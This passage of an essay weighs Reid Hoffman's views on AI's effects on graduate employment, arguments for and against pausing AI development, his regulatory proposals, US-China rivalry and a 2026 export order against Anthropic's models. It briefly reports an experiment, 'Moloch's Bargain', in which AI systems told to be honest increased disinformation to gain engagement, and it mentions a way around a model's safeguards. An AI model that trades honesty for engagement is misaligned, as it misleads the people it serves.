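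Hoffman thinks they will, since organisations need people who can show them how to use AI. Some surely do, but a company may need only a few such people, and their advantage will shrink as older colleagues learn the same tools. LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, is also hopeful about the young. According to Royle (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO warns the job market is 'frozen'*, he thinks employers may assume that young people know AI even if they know no more than their elders. That assumption could help young applicants compete with older ones, but not with each other.

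Experience is harder to acquire than skill with a tool. Lichtenberg reported that by mid-2026, 35% of entry-level job advertisements asked for at least three years of experience. Junior employees have usually learned judgement by doing routine work under supervision, which is the work AI does most easily. Senior employees can use AI to do some of these tasks themselves, and juniors who use it still lack their years of practice. Employers will eventually need new senior people, but each company has a reason to let another one train them.

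### The employment figures of 2026

Graduates find it harder to get work than they did before the pandemic. Lichtenberg cited research that put their unemployment at 5.6% in 2026, up from 3.6% in 2019. Pandemic overhiring should matter less with each year that passes, so a rate this high in 2026 is awkward for that part of Hoffman's explanation. On the other hand, it was about the same as the 5.8% that Roose had reported a year earlier, although AI had improved a great deal in between. (The two figures may not define graduates in the same way.)

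Few people who already have a career report losing a job to AI. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in summer 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, while 6% had taken a kind of job that did not exist before AI and 9% credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). This is good evidence that AI had not yet displaced a large share of workers. It is weak evidence about graduates looking for a first job, because they had no job to lose.

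Even 3% of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would be nearly 5 million people, although with a sample of this size the true share could easily be a percentage point higher or lower. Workers may also be wrong about the reason. A company that is cutting costs may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI, a practice that el Kaliouby and Hoffman both call "AI washing", while an employee whose tasks were given to a machine may never find out.

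A Goldman Sachs tracker cited by Lichtenberg estimated that in June 2026 AI was eliminating about 11,000 more American jobs a month than it created, down from 16,000 in April, and that young people bore a disproportionate share of the loss. At the June rate, the loss would be about 130,000 jobs a year, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of American employment and far from a bloodbath. But a net figure can hide much larger movements, because a new job offsets a lost one even if the person who lost the old job could not do the new one.

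### How fast organisations change

AI has improved very quickly, but its measured effects on employment are still modest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI in people's work, and argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change. One of their examples is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned the layout of the whole factory, which took decades.

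Hoffman made a similar point in his June 2025 interview with Masters of Scale. He said companies naturally want to replace a person with an AI agent, but that this fails because the work has to be reorganised. In January 2026 he added that individuals and very small organisations find this reorganisation easiest. If so, large employers will take years to replace most of their staff, and people already in work will have some time to adapt.

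Slow change protects newcomers much less than existing staff. A company has to redesign its work to replace a department with AI, but it can stop hiring juniors just by leaving vacancies unfilled. Managers can do that as soon as they expect AI to reduce their need for staff, even if they turn out to be wrong. The new kinds of job that Hoffman hopes for probably do depend on companies reorganising their work. The losses could therefore come years before the gains, and fall mostly on people who have not yet started work.

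Slow adoption can also mislead people about which careers are safe. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but mills did not use the machine widely until after decades of improvement. The number of handloom weavers kept growing for much of that time.

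## Should governments slow AI down?

A slower pace would give safety researchers and displaced workers more time, but Hoffman has opposed pausing AI since at least 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### Hoffman's case against a pause

That June, Hoffman explained his opposition on Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023). He said that every month of delay denies people medical advice and tutoring that AI could give them. He also thought that larger models were turning out to be easier to align with human wishes, though he admitted that this was not yet proven. He had already argued to some of the letter's supporters that developers who care about society would pause and the others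 would not, so the careless ones would take the lead.

Greenberg objected that as models become more capable, their failures become more dangerous, even if rarer. If each generation of models fails half as often but each failure does three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half. Hoffman called this a great point and said his main worry was bad people using AI. That December, Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'* that Hoffman saw AI's risks as speed bumps.

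In 2025 Hoffman put more weight on the need to learn through development and on competition with China. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he would not slow development to settle questions about harmful uses, because "we have to discover it as we go". After DeepSeek's success that January, he told Goldman that it was crucial for America to stay at the forefront. He also pointed out that DeepSeek's own service censors its answers, and asked which countries' technology should set the standard for the world.

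The harm done by delaying AI has to be weighed against the harm a pause might prevent. If AI medical advice would save a million lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 500,000 deaths that could have been avoided. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 16,000, but nobody knows whether a pause would do that.

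A pause in training larger models need not delay medical advice. In a late 2025 conversation in the Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*, Hoffman said companies could put a medical assistant on every phone within months if liability law allowed it. More powerful models would not remove the legal obstacle he described. His argument about delay is stronger for new drugs, which may well depend on better models.

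The syllogism works against a voluntary pause. But the 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the developers would not agree. A national law would also bind careless domestic companies, leaving only foreign ones free to continue.

How much a national pause would cost depends on the size of the lead. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be in front, so Hoffman's wish to keep careful developers ahead is also a reason to let them spend some of their lead on safety. (OpenAI's own pause in September 2026 lasted less than two weeks.)

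DeepSeek is also weaker evidence for racing than it appears. Hoffman told Goldman that, as far as he understood, DeepSeek had needed access to ChatGPT to train its model the way it did. If followers learn from the leaders' models, a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too, and racing ahead helps the followers catch up.

### The comparison with cars

Hoffman also applies his comparison with cars to regulation. Driving licences and safety rules, like better brakes, came after people had started to drive. "You get on the road and then solve it as you go," he said in *Here's How LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman Says AI Needs to Be Regulated* (2025).

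In 1865, before modern cars existed, the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle. Motoring could not develop until Parliament dropped the rule for light vehicles in 1896. This is good evidence that regulators need experience to know which rules are useful. Legislators who try to imagine every danger of AI could easily make similar mistakes.

But the history of cars also shows how slowly people can act on what they learn. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. Society could withstand the delay because each crash harmed only the people nearby. Hoffman told Greenberg that cars cause about 40,000 deaths and 400,000 injuries a year in the United States, and that people still think driving is worthwhile. Human extinction would leave nobody to write better rules, and a one-in-200,000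 chance of it amounts to as many deaths, on average, as a year of those crashes.

Greenberg asked about a much larger risk, comparing it with boarding a plane that had a 10% chance of crashing. Hoffman answered that some people will always consider such a risk acceptable and build the technology anyway, so careful people should build it first. His answer addresses who should take the risk, but having careful people build first lowers the risk only if they can make the technology safer.

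Today's car rules also include checks before use. A driver needs a licence before driving alone. European authorities must approve a new model before its maker can sell it, while the United States lets manufacturers certify that they have met federal standards. These rules came after long experience with cars, as Hoffman would expect, but they show that such experience can lead governments to require permission in advance.

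### The rules he accepts

Hoffman does want some regulation. In his Associated Press interview of January 2025, which Fortune carried, he agreed that it was time to ease up on the Biden administration's regulation of technology. Yet he told the Council on Foreign Relations that same week that Biden's executive order on AI was very well developed. The two answers are compatible, since the first question was about technology in general. His interviews of 2025 and early 2026 contain several fairly specific proposals:

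- **Safety plans:** Developers should have a security plan, test their models for dangerous uses, and be able to tell the government what they found.
- **Audits:** Large technology companies should give audited answers to a set list of questions. Some answers could be public and others only for confidential government review.
- **Penalties that rise with harm:** His example was terrorist videos on social media. A company would pay little if one person saw a video, more at 10,000 viewers and more again at 100,000, and would decide for itself how to prevent this.
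- **Children:** Companies should report to parents on their children's use. He thinks that age checks could be right about 98% of the time without much difficulty.
- **Medical assistants:** In Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, he asked for a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for companies whose assistants sometimes make mistakes, provided they remind users to see a doctor if they can.

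The protection for medical assistants would loosen the law. The other proposals would mostly give officials information or punish companies after something has gone wrong. Hoffman told the Council that requiring companies to get a regulator's approval generally does not work for fast-moving software. He also compared the European Union to the referee in a football match between America and China, and said that the referee never wins. This is a fair warning to a region that wants its own AI industry, but it is not an argument against regulation.

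Zoomers, who want maximum speed, would presumably resist even the audits. Pause advocates want governments to be able to stop development before the harm occurs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

Hoffman came closest to that position in 2023, when he told Greenberg that developers should approach AI that radically improves itself very carefully, "if at all, maybe never". He proposed no law, and said only that the groups he worked with were paying attention to the issue. The penalties he prefers would not help, because they work best when harm comes in small, measurable amounts, and fining a company after an irreversible catastrophe would be useless.

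### Competition between companies and countries

Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, challenges Hoffman's belief that careful developers will stay careful. He invented infinite scroll, which loads more material when a user reaches the bottom of a page, and he watched social media companies use it to hold people's attention. He told Hoffman in their 2025 conversation that the experience taught him that "incentives eat intentions". He thinks AI companies are releasing a technology they cannot control, under the greatest possible pressure to cut corners.

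Raskin cited *Moloch's Bargain*, an experiment in which AI systems competed for sales, likes and attention. By his account, researchers told the systems to be honest, but the systems increased disinformation by 188% to gain 8% more engagement. If competition affects companies similarly, racing to stay ahead could make careful developers less careful.

Hoffman largely accepted that incentives have this effect, adding that it grows with scale and time. But he called pause letters "frankly dumb", because the people who write them imagine that nearly everyone will slow down together. He wants critics to take the race as given and look for ways to improve the odds of a good outcome. He favours better control of AI but thinks complete control is unattainable.

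Raskin wants developers to coordinate so that they can build AI differently, not simply pause. On this, he and Hoffman are closer than they sound. A rule that binds every competitor changes the race, and Hoffman already accepts such rules for audits and children. He has not explained why binding audits are possible but a binding limit on the most dangerous training is not. The best explanation is probably that a country acting alone loses little by requiring audits but could lose its lead by limiting training.

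Their discussion of suicide also showed a weakness in the comparison with cars. Hoffman guessed that chatbots had prevented more suicides than they had caused. Raskin, who disclosed that he and his colleagues had served as expert witnesses in cases against OpenAI and Character.AI, replied that only the companies could find out, and that they avoid looking because the findings could make them liable. Police, by contrast, record car crashes whether or not the manufacturer wants them to. Hoffman agreed "1000%" on the need for transparency laws, which in effect concedes that wide use will not teach society enough unless governments make companies share what they learn.

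In January 2024, Robert Wright pressed Hoffman on whether people can and should slow AI down (Wright (2024), *Techno-Optimism vs. Techno-Pessimism*). In March 2025, he pressed him on China, including the American chip war and Hoffman's idea of "co-opetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition (Wright (2025), *Reid Hoffman's p(bloom)*). Wright has since written *The God Test*. When he discussed the book with Lawfare, the host said one of his arguments was that the idea of a race with China is self-defeating.

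A race between countries could be self-defeating, because if each speeds up in case the other does, both have less time for safety and neither gains much of a lead. Each would be better off if both slowed down, but worse off if it slowed down alone. Hoffman's argument explains why a country would hesitate to stop first, but it doesn't rule out an agreement to stop together, and "co-opetition" seems to leave room for one.

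Hoffman replies that the rivalry involves real differences in values. He told Raskin that China is the main country using AI for mass surveillance of civilians, and that some American developers would keep racing even without China. Both points make an agreement harder to reach. But the surveillance also gives Americans a reason to want limits on what China builds, and they are unlikely to get those limits without accepting some themselves.

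Governments were not close to such an agreement in early 2025. Kevin Roose reported on the AI Action Summit in Paris in the 14 February episode of *Hard Fork*, and The New York Times's episode notes describe "a conspicuous lack of action on the safety front". His report, which was not a response to Hoffman, supports Hoffman's doubts about a worldwide pause, but it also suggests that too little steering was a more immediate danger than too much.

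### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company withdrew both until 1 July. According to Lichtenberg, the order followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about a way around Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic was already trying to fix. Many cybersecurity experts thought the order disproportionate.

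Hoffman, who invests in both Anthropic and OpenAI, discussed the order with Masters of Scale on 17 June, while the models were still unavailable. He called the order broadly bad news and saw no principle or predictable rule behind it. Because officials had not acted against OpenAI, he suspected they were punishing Anthropic, with which they had already quarrelled. But he acknowledged that Anthropic's models might pose a different cybersecurity risk, and said the government should intervene against major threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism when necessary.

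His criticism of the method is persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of solving problems as they arise. Predictable intervention requires officials to decide beforehand which capabilities are too dangerous, who will test for them and how a company can appeal. A government that waits for a danger to appear before writing the rules will probably have to improvise when the danger is urgent, which is what Hoffman objected to.

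Hoffman's statements seem to allow a limited check before release, though he has not endorsed one. Developers would test their strongest models for a short list of catastrophic uses and give officials the audited results. Companies could release a model by default, but the government could delay it on published grounds that applied equally to every developer. Unlike under a general licence, officials would have to justify the delay, but the check would still be a form of prior approval for the most capable models.

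An executive order issued the same month offered a milder option, a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. This fits Hoffman's preference for partnership between government and industry, but his objection to a voluntary pause also applies here, because careful companies will take part and careless ones can decline. If that is a good reason to reject a voluntary pause, it is also a good reason to make testing compulsory.

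Hoffman gave a further reason for delay on 22 July in his essay *Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here*, whose subtitle warns that "AI helps attackers first and defenders second" and that the dangerous years between the two have begun. In 2023 he had told Greenberg that good people should get powerful AI first and build the defences. A developer could arrange that by giving banks, hospitals and software companies a new model a few weeks before everyone else, but it would have to delay the general release.
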